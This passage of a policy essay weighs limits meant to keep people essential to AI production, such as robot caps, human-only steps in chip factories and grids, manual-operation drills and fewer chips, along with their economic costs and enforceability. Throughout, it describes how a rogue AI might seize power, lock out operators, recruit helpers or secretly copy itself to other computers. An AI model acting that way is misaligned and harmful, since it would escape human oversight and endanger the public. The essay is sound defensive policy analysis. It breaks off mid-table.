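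Limiting robots might also hold back their skills. According to Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist quoted by KQED, today's language models draw on 100,000 years' worth of data, while the largest dataset for humanoids contains about one year's worth. Fewer working robots would produce less robot data. But language models already control robots they have barely practised with, and AI that learned well from simulation or video would need much less real-world experience. A limit on robots can therefore slow improvements in their skills only a little unless the law also slows AI research.

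The objection is weaker in the case that matters most, where an AI system breaks the limit by seizing power. The system would start with few robots, and perhaps with no factory that could make more without human help. So it would have to rely on people for longer, and some of them might find out what was happening and refuse to cooperate.

Lawmakers could also avoid a sudden end by raising the cap on a schedule. If the cap doubled every three years, it would take 27 years to rise from 20,000 robots to ten million. Each increase could depend on shutdown drills, security tests and a count of the people still needed to run the AI supply chain, and the government could cancel the next increase if the results were bad.

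## Could people be kept essential in chip factories, mines and power plants?

A cap on robots protects technicians' jobs only indirectly. A law could also reserve certain physical steps of AI production for people, such as servicing the machines that print advanced chips. This is the least developed of the proposals, and no government appears to have drafted such a rule. But rules have long required ports, railways and nuclear plants to employ people whether or not their owners wanted to, and some of those rules have lasted much better than others.

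### What people have suggested

CleanTechnica's *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety* (2025) proposes banning AI from controlling power stations, gas lines and water treatment plants. Inspectors already visit most of these sites, so the article says they would catch illegal use without much extra work. The ban is meant to stop a rogue AI from causing a disaster through this equipment, but it would also keep human operators in their jobs. Inspectors might miss some illegal use, because an operator could follow an AI's advice on a phone and leave no trace in the control system.

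Some people have suggested, usually in a sentence or two, designing data centres that cannot run without human labour. In her debate with Lee, Cotra said that the number and expertise of the people AI needs would probably matter more to policymakers than whether AI is fully self-sufficient, but she did not propose a rule to keep that number high.

Research on international AI agreements covers chip factories in much more detail, but mostly as places to count chips or stop making them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, notes that fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, so the supply is fairly easy to monitor. Having so few factories would also help inspectors enforce a rule requiring human staff.

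### Which steps to reserve

A step is a good candidate for keeping people essential if it happens at only a few sites, so that inspectors can visit them all, and if companies cannot avoid it by using another machine or supplier. AI systems should also stop running soon after the work stops. The workers must be able to refuse, which is possible only if nobody can quickly replace them and their refusal would not do terrible harm to the public.

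| Step | Few sites? | Hard to replace? | Would AI stop soon? | Could workers refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing lithography machines | Yes | Yes, for now | No | Yes |
| Running chip factories | Yes | Yes, for now | No | Yes, at a high cost to other industries |
| Restarting a power grid | A few key stations in each grid | Partly | Yes, after a blackout | Only by leaving homes and hospitals dark |
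| Maintaining data centres | No, thousands | No | Gradually | Yes, but others could take over |

ASML's most advanced lithography machines make ultraviolet light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second. The tin slowly dirties the mirror that collects the light, and specialists have to clean or replace it. If the specialists stopped working, the machines would stop too, but data centres would still have power and AI systems could keep running for years on the chips they already had. Reserving this work for people would therefore limit AI's growth much more than it would threaten an AI already in control.

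Mines have the same weakness. Most of the very pure quartz that the chip industry uses to hold molten silicon comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene shut the mines there for weeks, and chip factories kept running on the quartz they had in stock.

An AI system that relied on the grid would urgently need engineers to restart it after a complete blackout, because the system could not run for long on backup fuel. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so engineers begin with the few that do not, such as some hydroelectric dams, and use them to power up a line to the next station. They then reconnect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand matched. After the blackout of April 2025, Spain's engineers needed about 16 hours to restore the transmission network. But an AI system would need these engineers only after a blackout, and a data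 centre with its own gas turbines might not need them at all.

Data-centre maintenance is probably the job in which it would be hardest to keep people essential. Failed servers come out of standard racks, so a fairly simple robot could learn to swap them, and an owner could train new staff quickly. A law would have to require people at several steps of AI production, because the workers whose absence would disrupt AI soonest are also the easiest to replace.

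Choosing steps with few sites also has a drawback. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment, so that governments have fewer factories to watch. But an AI that depends on a dozen factories in two or three countries would also have fewer people to recruit or threaten than one that depends on a hundred factories around the world.

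### Work that only the law requires

Suppose a law requires a human operator in the control room of an automated power station. If an AI system took over and locked the operator out, the station would keep running. But if the station's switches had no motors, the AI would need a person to close them by hand. Only the manual switches would obstruct an AI that ignored the law. The operator could still help before a takeover by noticing something odd and reporting it.

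Lawmakers could make more steps technically depend on people by banning the machines that would replace them. Work that takes years to learn would be a much better choice than work that needs no training. For example, every large data centre might have a main switch that cut the power once a week unless somebody reset it on site, with no way to operate it remotely. Anyone could reset the switch, so if there were 500 such data centres, an AI system would need only about 500 helpers, and it could hire them with an ordinary job advertisement. A robot with a simple gripper could also do the job.

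Machines may replace people even in skilled work. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless iron-ore trains in Western Australia since 2018. Regulators would have to keep testing whether the best available machines could do each job reserved for people, and stop companies from installing any that could.

In chip factories, as in data centres, a shortage of trained workers would be a much bigger obstacle than wages. A 2005 study quoted in Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* puts labour at less than 10% of costs in the newest American factories at the time. At that share, doubling the staff would raise costs by less than a tenth.

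### The dockworkers' contract

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts have one of the strictest limits on automation in any industry. Before their three-day strike in October 2024, their union declared that "the preservation of jobs and historical work functions is nonnegotiable" (Fortune, 2024). Nearly 99% of voting members approved the resulting contract in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

The longshore contract bans equipment "devoid of human interaction", as the previous one did, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Employers also need the union's agreement before they introduce any new technology, and disputes go to binding arbitration. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* adds that new technology may not reduce staff or hours. Each crane that stacks containers in the yard needs at least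 one worker, who may operate it remotely, but the cranes that unload ships may not be operated remotely. These terms last until September 2030.

An employer that breaks the contract might have to pay penalties of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The top basic wage for dockworkers will reach $63 an hour, and a worker on that wage would then earn about $126,000 for 2,000 hours. An employer that broke the contract to replace more than about 29 such workers would save more in wages than it paid in penalties. The threat of another strike probably deters employers more than the penalties do.

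The ban on full automation appears to have held so far, but partly automated cranes have kept spreading. When the two sides reached their deal, the Port of Virginia planned to add 36 of them to the 116 it already had. Employers agreed to create one job for each such crane, but Labor Notes points out that the port would still need more workers without automation. In New Jersey, the new workers will maintain the cranes rather than operate them. This could be better for human control, because a good mechanic is harder to replace than somebody who watches a screen.

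The West Coast is a rough comparison, because a separate union there accepted fully automated cranes. A study funded by that union found that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach eliminated 535,848 hours of work and $41.8 million in wages a year, according to Transport Topics' *Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union*. SupplyChainBrain puts the loss at nearly 5% of roughly 13,000 jobs, or about 650. The lost hours would fill only about 270 full-time jobs, so the study must count many part-time workers.

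Even without a ban, West Coast ports automated slowly. The port of Los Angeles got its first automated cargo equipment in 2014, but by late 2023 only three of the 12 terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach had any automation, according to UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023). GAO, which investigates federal policy for the US Congress, asked 34 port authorities, terminal operators and other industry representatives why ports had been slow to automate. Some said labour agreements made automation harder, but a few said automated equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it might be worn out. Two operators found that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional machines after several years. Caltrans, California's transport department, also describes the evidence on productivity as mixed.

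The dockworkers' contract has therefore had a fairly easy test, since it bans machines that many ports would not have bought anyway. A chip factory's owner would have a much stronger reason to fight a staffing rule if robots could help open new factories years earlier.

### Train crews and nuclear operators

American railways kept employing firemen long after their original work, tending the boilers of steam locomotives, had disappeared. A 1937 agreement kept them on most of the diesel locomotives that replaced steam. The unions said a second person in the cab made trains safer, while the railways complained of paying people to do nothing. In 1963 Congress sent the dispute to arbitration, and the arbitrators let railways phase out about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards.

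The dispute about safety continued as crews got smaller. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum of two people per train in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019 after a change of president, and adopted a similar rule in 2024 after another. The rule has exceptions, especially for small railways. The agency admitted in 2016 that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe than two-person crews. Most large freight railways already used two people, so the rule mainly protected existing jobs, and its effect on accidents would be hard to detect.

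Nuclear plants have kept human operators for much longer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires at least four licensed operators, two of them with senior licences, on every shift at a site with one running reactor. Nobody without a licence may handle the controls. The NRC set these numbers in 1983, after operators at Three Mile Island misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling during the 1979 accident. Every large American plant has to follow the rule, so there is no comparison group for measuring how many accidents it has prevented.

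The rule has probably lasted because operators do skilled work that the public wants people to do, and because NRC inspectors are based at every plant. But the NRC has relaxed the rule when the work changed. In 2021 it accepted a plan by the reactor company NuScale to run up to 12 small reactors with a crew of three, because the reactors are designed to cool themselves in an emergency without human action. An AI company could make a similar argument for each chip factory or power plant it automated.

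These rules also do little to protect workers who refuse to work. In 2012 the owner of the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts locked out its union workers during a contract dispute and kept the reactor running for weeks with managers and replacements. The plant still had as many licensed operators as the law required. A rule meant to preserve human control would need to prevent such replacements, at least when workers stop because they think an AI system is out of control.

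### How people forget the work

A law could keep the required number of people in a plant while they slowly lost the ability to run it. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this problem in factories and other industrial processes. Machines take over the routine work and leave people to handle rare emergencies, so operators get little practice in the skills those emergencies demand.

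Some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even though they rarely flew by hand. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Similarly, a technician might remember how to replace a pump but not how to work out which pump had failed.

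Skills may start to fade within months. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the fall.

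Losing these skills also makes it harder to switch AI off. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but have no workable way to manage without it. They suggest maintaining independent backup systems, keeping human experts and testing the switch to manual operation in advance.

Manual operation can work well when people are ready for it. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening switches remotely. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. The equipment was old enough to have manual controls, and the crews knew how to use them.

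A law could require each plant to show that it can run for 72 hours without AI. The test should come with little warning and include the newest staff. Operators would lose the AI's forecasts, recommended settings and sorted alarms, but keep their ordinary instruments. Inspectors would record how long operators took to bring the plant under stable control, and whether anyone on the night shift had the authority to switch the AI off. After the test, the AI might be limited to giving advice for a while, so that people could compare its advice with their own decisions.

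The NRC already requires something close to this of reactor operators, who must pass a practical test every year to keep their licences. American rules for restarting the grid require much less of some field crews, only two hours of special training every two years. More practice need not be expensive. If a plant had five crews and each ran it without AI for three days a year, the plant would run manually for 15 days, or 4% of the year. If output fell by a tenth on those days, the plant would lose about 0.4% of its annual output.

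A 72-hour test without AI would be less informative at a chip factory, because wafers take months to finish. Staff could keep every machine running for three days without showing that they could find the cause of a defect. A better rule might require people to run one production line in ten without AI all year. Chips from those lines would cost more, but the engineers would practise diagnosing faults as part of their ordinary work.

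### Making fewer chips

Governments could also reduce the supply of AI chips, whoever makes them. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (April 2026), the AI researcher David Krueger proposed getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand over chips missing from official records. Krueger thinks an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to bring in other countries, and sees the United States as the main obstacle.

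Krueger argues that this would avoid two worse outcomes. If dangerous AI became cheap to build, governments might gradually adopt mass surveillance to find anyone building it. If a disaster took them by surprise, they might bomb data centres and risk a world war. But the plan would become less effective over time, as more countries learned to make advanced chips and AI models needed fewer of them.

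Closing a chip factory does not depend on workers noticing a danger and refusing to help. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that outsiders could confirm the closure with satellite images and electricity records. Reopening would also be slow. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the chip supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that nobody can currently make frontier AI chips in secret, because the factory would be too large and complex to hide.

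Closing chip factories would do little about existing chips, though, so Krueger wants to collect those chips as well as stop production. The weakness of a staffing rule is that it lets the number of chips keep growing as long as people help make them.

Krueger says consumers would give up little besides AI, since phones and laptops have hardly improved in recent years. But people still need new phones when old ones break, and the most advanced factories make far more chips for other products than for AI. Governments could avoid much of this harm by leaving the factories open and controlling what they make. The options in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* include capping the number of chips and allowing only authorised designs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would similarly keep today's useful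 AI services available while tracking AI chips and limiting the size of training runs.

Leaving some factories open would also keep their engineers in practice. If the factories closed, those engineers would have to find other work, and Krueger accepts that governments might need to watch them to make sure nobody hired them to make chips in secret. After ten or twenty years, many would have retired or forgotten the details. Both an AI system trying to restart chip production and a government that had decided it was safe to do so would then have fewer experts to recruit.

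## What would the restrictions cost?

The cost of each restriction depends mainly on how much AI and robots would otherwise add to the economy, and economists disagree enormously about that. If the gains are modest, the world could afford most of the limits fairly easily, but if full automation would multiply output, a single rule that kept people essential could become one of the most expensive laws ever passed. The restrictions would also affect different groups. Approval rules would mostly cost the companies that use agents, while limits on AI research would make patients wait longer for new medicines. Limits on robots would be hardest on countries that are short of workers.

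### Supervisors' time and slower work

Checking an AI system's work can take up most of the time the system saves. *GDPval* (2025), a test by OpenAI with tasks from 44 occupations, found that professionals took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt at it. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, was 90 times as fast as a person, so it took about 4.5 minutes. But experts preferred its work to the human version only 39% of the time. If an expert reviewed every attempt and redid the other 61%, the work went only 1.12 times as fast as without AI:

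404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) ≈ 1.12

Today's models are much better, so experts would have less to redo, but they would still have to review the work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that review time alone limits the speedup to about 3.6 times, even for a model that makes no mistakes. A law that required a person to check everything would therefore lose most of the speedup a good agent could provide. If an expert had to review only one task in a hundred, that model would be about 72 times as fast as a person.

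Such a law would cost nothing extra where companies would check the work anyway. In Lijo's model, checking pays for itself as long as the share of work with an error is above:

*q* = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

Here *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error, *R* the time it takes to fix one, and *c* the time lost if nobody catches it. If these are 5, 10 and 600 minutes, a company should check any system that makes errors in more than about 0.85% of its work. Below that rate, an approval rule would cost the company more than it saved. But the company counts only the damage it has to pay for. An agent that secretly copied itself to other computers might do far more harm to other people than to its owner, which is a good reason to have a law.

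Companies could reduce the burden by choosing systems that are easier to supervise. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's.

Even so, companies will probably resent approval rules more over time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation keeps getting cheaper while checking gets more expensive, because checking requires scarce experts and the results of long tasks take time to appear. Companies would therefore save more and more by skipping the checks.

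The total cost could still be small. In the earlier example, 100 million agents that each made one request a day needed about a million supervisors. At $100,000 a year each, those supervisors would cost $100 billion a year, less than 0.1% of world output (roughly $120 trillion). If each agent made ten requests a day, the cost would approach 1%.

### Delayed medicine and science

Scientists could keep using AI under a ban on automated AI research. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes AI as a tool that makes scientists more productive, without replacing them, by helping them search huge numbers of combinations, such as possible molecules. A ban would leave those gains in place but delay better tools.

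The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole process. Suppose scientists need four years to find a new drug and eight years to test it on patients. AI that cut the search to one year would bring the drug to patients three years sooner. A better model that cut the search to a week would save only about one more year, because the trials would still take eight years. If a ban delayed that better model, each drug that scientists began looking for during the delay would arrive about a year later than it could have.

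The restrictions would do much more harm if the better model could find treatments that today's models never would, or make long trials unnecessary. If one such treatment would save a million lives a year, delaying it by five years would result in five million more deaths.

### Missing robots and dearer chips

A cap on general-purpose robots would cost almost nothing at first, because so few of them do useful work. Suppose again that there are 20,000 useful robots and that without a cap their number would double every year. If each did the work of one person who earns $40,000 a year, holding the number at 20,000 would cost about $400 billion in the ninth year, or 0.3% of today's world output. In the twelfth year it would cost $3.3 trillion, or nearly 3%. These figures don't subtract the cost of building and repairing the robots, or add the value of the extra work they could do at night. Each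 year the cap lasted, companies would have about twice as much to gain from ending it.

The shortage would affect ageing countries first. Japan's health ministry estimated in 2024 that the country would need about 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022. Under the production cap in the earlier example, the world would never have more than 500,000 general-purpose robots, and Japanese care homes alone could use them all. Higher pay and immigration could fill part of the gap, but other rich countries are ageing too and would compete for the same carers. Governments could reduce the effect by exempting specialised machines, such as hoists that lift patients out of bed, which would be little use to an AI trying to take over.

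If rules required chip factories to keep human workers, the wages would add little to the price of chips. Even doubling the staff would probably add less than $100 billion a year to costs, compared with world chip sales of about $1 trillion. Delays caused by a shortage of technicians could cost much more. If a company had borrowed $20 billion at 10% interest to build a factory, each year the factory stood idle would cost it $2 billion in interest, enough to pay 20,000 technicians $100,000 each.

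### How much growth is at stake

Stopping automation altogether would be extremely expensive in the long run. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used. By 2023, they would have lost 87% of the growth in productivity, meaning growth in output that extra workers and machines do not explain. The estimate is rough because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". Even half that loss would be huge, but the restrictions under discussion would cover far fewer tasks, and for a shorter time.

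Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth vary widely, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply that AI will add about 0.12 percentage points a year. In a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, machines take over all work within 20 years and growth rises from about 2% to 18% a year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews models in which growth exceeds 30% a year. The table shows what each forecast would mean after ten years.

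| Forecast | Growth a year | Output after ten years, compared with growth of 2.07% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 2.2% | 1% higher |
| Korinek and Suh | Rises from 2% towards 18% | About 40% higher |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 11 times as high |

The highest forecasts rest on the same reasoning as the industrial explosion, in which an economy can manufacture its own workers. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would pass 30% a year if the computing needed to replace one worker cost less than:

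*s*^(10/7) × $150,000

Here *s* is the share of income that people save and invest. At Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate of $15,000 for each AI worker, people would have to save about a fifth of their income, as people in many countries already do. If AI needed ten times as much computing, they would have to save all their income. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, but chips keep getting cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

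Jones and Tonetti doubt that growth will speed up so soon, because "weak links" limit production. If a car factory automated 99 of its 100 tasks, it could still make cars only as fast as people could do the remaining task. They project that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues much as it has since 1950. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, they project explosive growth, but not until around 2060. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to this disagreement about bottlenecks.

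Automated AI research could remove the bottlenecks sooner. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. Real growth could not do that, and the simulation is simple. But Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast also looks doubtful now that AI has taken over so much programming so quickly.

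A law that reserved one step of chip-making for people would deliberately create a weak link. Hardly anyone would notice the effect if Acemoglu is right that AI will add little to growth. If growth would otherwise be explosive, the law could prevent most of it, but people would also have the least time to notice they were losing control during such rapid growth.

A restriction would probably cost the least in its early years. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner. Companies have to automate nearly every task before growth takes off, but someone could do enormous harm by using AI to break one important link, such as the financial system.

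### Taxes on robots

Most economic research on deliberately slowing automation is about inequality. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, model an economy in which robots replace people in routine jobs and make everyone else more productive. People choose an occupation when they are young and cannot change it later. The government wants to help routine workers but can see only what people earn, not what kind of work they do. If it gave generous support to everyone on a low income, workers in non-routine jobs could cut their hours to qualify. A robot tax reduces this incentive by narrowing the wage gap between the two groups.

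The best tax in the model is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after that. It then drops to zero, because the workers who chose routine jobs before robots became cheap have retired. The model assumes robots will always help people in some skilled jobs rather than replace them, so it is a poor guide to full automation.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) calculates the best tax on robots mainly from their measured effect on wages at different income levels, so it doesn't have to model how people and robots divide the work. It uses data from Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that one extra robot for every 1,000 American workers lowered wages by about 0.4% between 1990 and 2007, and that each robot in manufacturing replaced about 3.3 workers. The 2022 draft recommends a tax between 3.78% and 6.42%, but the published version lowers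 this to between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT News' *Should we tax robots?* Werning told MIT News that people who want a steep robot tax are right to favor a tax but want too high a rate. The best tax might fall further as robots spread, because each additional one would increase inequality less.

Neither model includes the risk that people lose control of AI, so their low recommended taxes are not evidence against stricter limits meant to prevent that. Taxes this low would do little to slow the spread of robots. If robots became a fifth cheaper each time their number doubled, and their number doubled every year, falling prices would cancel out a 5% tax in less than three months.

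Research by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman is more relevant to human control. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), they show that a society may do best to adopt a powerful technology gradually if its harms are uncertain and the companies that profit from it do not bear all of them. The case for waiting is stronger when the harm would be irreversible, because waiting lets people learn about the danger while they can still avoid it. A robot cap that rises on a schedule, with safety tests before each increase, would give people time to learn in this way.

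### Who gains and who loses

Restrictions would help workers most if they stopped automation before wages collapsed, because they would then protect both people's pay and their power to strike. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before machines have taken over all the work. But Trammell and Korinek find that full automation might instead raise wages. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 10% while output grew tenfold, workers would earn two-thirds more in total. In that case, restrictions would preserve workers' bargaining power but keep their pay lower than it would otherwise be.

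Established companies could gain a great deal from a cap on robot production. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 to make, but the cap raises its price to $150,000 by making robots scarce. If the law allows 100,000 robots a year, the companies with permits would make an extra $10 billion a year. A government could collect most of that money by auctioning the permits, and might spend it on care for the elderly. If it gave the permits to existing manufacturers, those companies would lobby to keep the cap even after it stopped being useful.

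Licences for advanced AI could also protect large companies from competition. A company with $20 billion in revenue could easily afford a safety audit that cost $20 million a year, but the same audit would ruin a start-up with $10 million in revenue. Inspectors would then have fewer companies to watch, but each company would have more influence over the government that employed the inspectors.

Poor countries might lose the most relative to what they have. An AI doctor is worth more where there are few human doctors. Governments in those countries would also have little say over limits that the United States and China agreed on.

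### A break-even calculation

Suppose a restriction costs 1% of world output a year for ten years and lowers the chance of a permanent loss of control by one percentage point. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, offers a way to compare the two. When American agencies write safety rules, they value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, it is worth about $100,000 to spare one person a 1% risk of death. Output per person in the United States is about $85,000 a year, so each American's share of the cost would be:

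10 × 1% × $85,000 = $8,500

If losing control killed everyone, the benefit would be almost 12 times the cost, and the restriction would need to lower the risk by only 0.085 percentage points to break even.

The result changes if people survive a loss of control, or if the restriction costs more. The table shows how much the restriction would have to reduce the risk to break even. The second row assumes that the restriction prevents all the extra growth in Korinek and Suh's scenario for ten years, which would cost about one and a half years' output in total.

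| Cost over ten years | If losing control means everyone dies | If people would consider it a tenth as bad as dying |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of output a year | 0.085 points | 0.85 points |
| All the extra growth in Korinek and Suh's scenario | 1.3 points | 13 points |

At a cost of 1% a year, the restriction is worth having in both cases if it lowers the risk by one point. The most important assumption is that it works, which nobody has measured. A limit that companies evaded might not lower the risk at all, and one that put a less careful country in the lead could raise it. At the higher cost, a one-point reduction would not justify the restriction in either case. However, extra income matters less to people as they get richer, so the second row probably overstates what they would lose.

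Jones also finds that the best level of spending depends heavily on how well safety measures work. The paper's main example assumes that spending could remove half of a 1% extinction risk, and that a full year's output would achieve half of that reduction. On those assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output a year on safety for ten years. Spending nothing is best mainly when the risk is low and the money would do little to reduce it. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

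None of these results depends on counting future generations, and counting them would make safety even more valuable. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. But Jones's model covers spending on safety in general, and a government that spent 1% of output on safety might reduce the risk more by funding alignment research than by restricting robots.

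### Lives lost to delay

The break-even calculation leaves out people who would die waiting for treatments that advanced AI might have discovered. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent AI might cure most diseases and even ageing. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligent AI now, with a chance *x* that it immediately kills everyone, would therefore increase life expectancy if:

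(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

That comparison is between launching now and never launching, but restrictions would probably only delay the launch. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligent AI would save nearly all of them, each year of delay would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. A one-point reduction would justify a delay of about 16 months. The restriction in the break-even example would therefore be worthwhile if it delayed superintelligent AI by one year, but not if it delayed it by ten. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often there should be no delay when the initial risk is low.

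In Bostrom's paper, the best plan under many assumptions is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Approval rules and limits on robots fit this plan better than a ban on automated AI research, because they would let AI keep working on medicine under supervision while restricting what else it could do.

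In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, a limit Bostrom acknowledges and leaves for later work. Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Average life expectancy doesn't show how extreme the gamble is, since at a 96% risk it would rise from 40 years to 56 even though everyone would almost certainly die at once. Haggstrom thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

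That majority might be hard to find, because people have very different amounts to lose. A healthy ten-year-old can expect to live about 70 more years even without superintelligent AI, and could wait decades for a safer version. An 85-year-old with cancer cannot wait that long and might reasonably vote against any restriction that slowed medical research.

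## Would companies and countries comply?

Even a restriction that most people wanted could fail if companies evaded it or a rival country ignored it. Governments can fine companies and imprison their managers, but nobody can do that to the United States or China. Each would probably comply only if it feared losing control of AI and could see that the other was complying too. By late 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but had announced no way to check that either was doing so.

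### Why rivals automate

Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to automate their armies and industry. A country that automates gains 2 points from growth. If only one automates, it gains another 3 points from its lead in power, and the other loses 3. But if either automates, machines might escape human control and harm both countries, a risk that each counts as a loss of *R* points.

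| First country | Second country | First country's score if *R* = 4 | First country's score if *R* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Automates | Holds back | +1 | −3 |
| Holds back | Automates | −7 | −11 |
| Automates | Automates | −2 | −6 |

When *R* is 4, the first country does better by automating, whatever the second does. The second country reasons the same way, so both automate and score −2, although both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

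The game changes if both countries think *R* is 8. Automating alone no longer pays, so each would hold back if it were sure the other would too. But each would still automate if the other did, because it would otherwise face the same danger and fall behind as well. Automating is worth 5 points in either case, 2 from growth and 3 from gaining a lead or not falling behind. Holding back removes the danger only if the other country also holds back. If the chance of that is *q*, holding back is better when:

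*q* × *R* > 5

Each country would have to be more than 62.5% sure that the other would comply if *R* is 8, but only more than 25% sure if *R* is 20. Inspections can raise *q*, and evidence that AI is hard to control can raise *R*.

The points are invented, but they help show which limits would be hardest to agree on. Relative power matters most in weapons and industry. An army that waited for human approval might lose to one that did not. If automated industry doubled every year, a country that started three years late would have one-eighth as much as its rival. But a country that kept human carers in its nursing homes would lose some money and no security. Governments would therefore most readily accept the limits that do least to prevent a takeover.

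A country could also threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's advanced AI project because the rival might lose control of the AI or use it to dominate everyone else. States may therefore sabotage such projects through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, and the threat alone might discourage anyone from starting one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". To reduce the risk of war, they suggest building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance what would provoke an attack. The threat would be much less credible against automated industry, because a country would have to bomb thousands of ordinary factories.

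Companies face similar incentives, but a government can change those incentives for all of them at once by passing a law. Without such a law, even worried companies keep developing AI. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown while the company's research was speeding up. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty and commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

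A law works only if breaking it is worse for the offender than obeying it. Under ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British proposal, a company that automated AI research could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of £50 billion, the maximum fine would be £5 billion. If inspectors had a one in five chance of catching it, the expected fine would be at most £1 billion, which the company might accept in exchange for a few months' lead over its competitors. The bill would also allow life sentences for individuals, which would probably worry executives more.

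### What could outsiders check?

Checking on a rival country is harder than checking on a company at home, because the rival's government may be helping to cheat. Some limits would be much easier for an outsider to check than others.

| Limit | What inspectors could check | How a country could cheat | How well checks might work |
|---|---|---|---|
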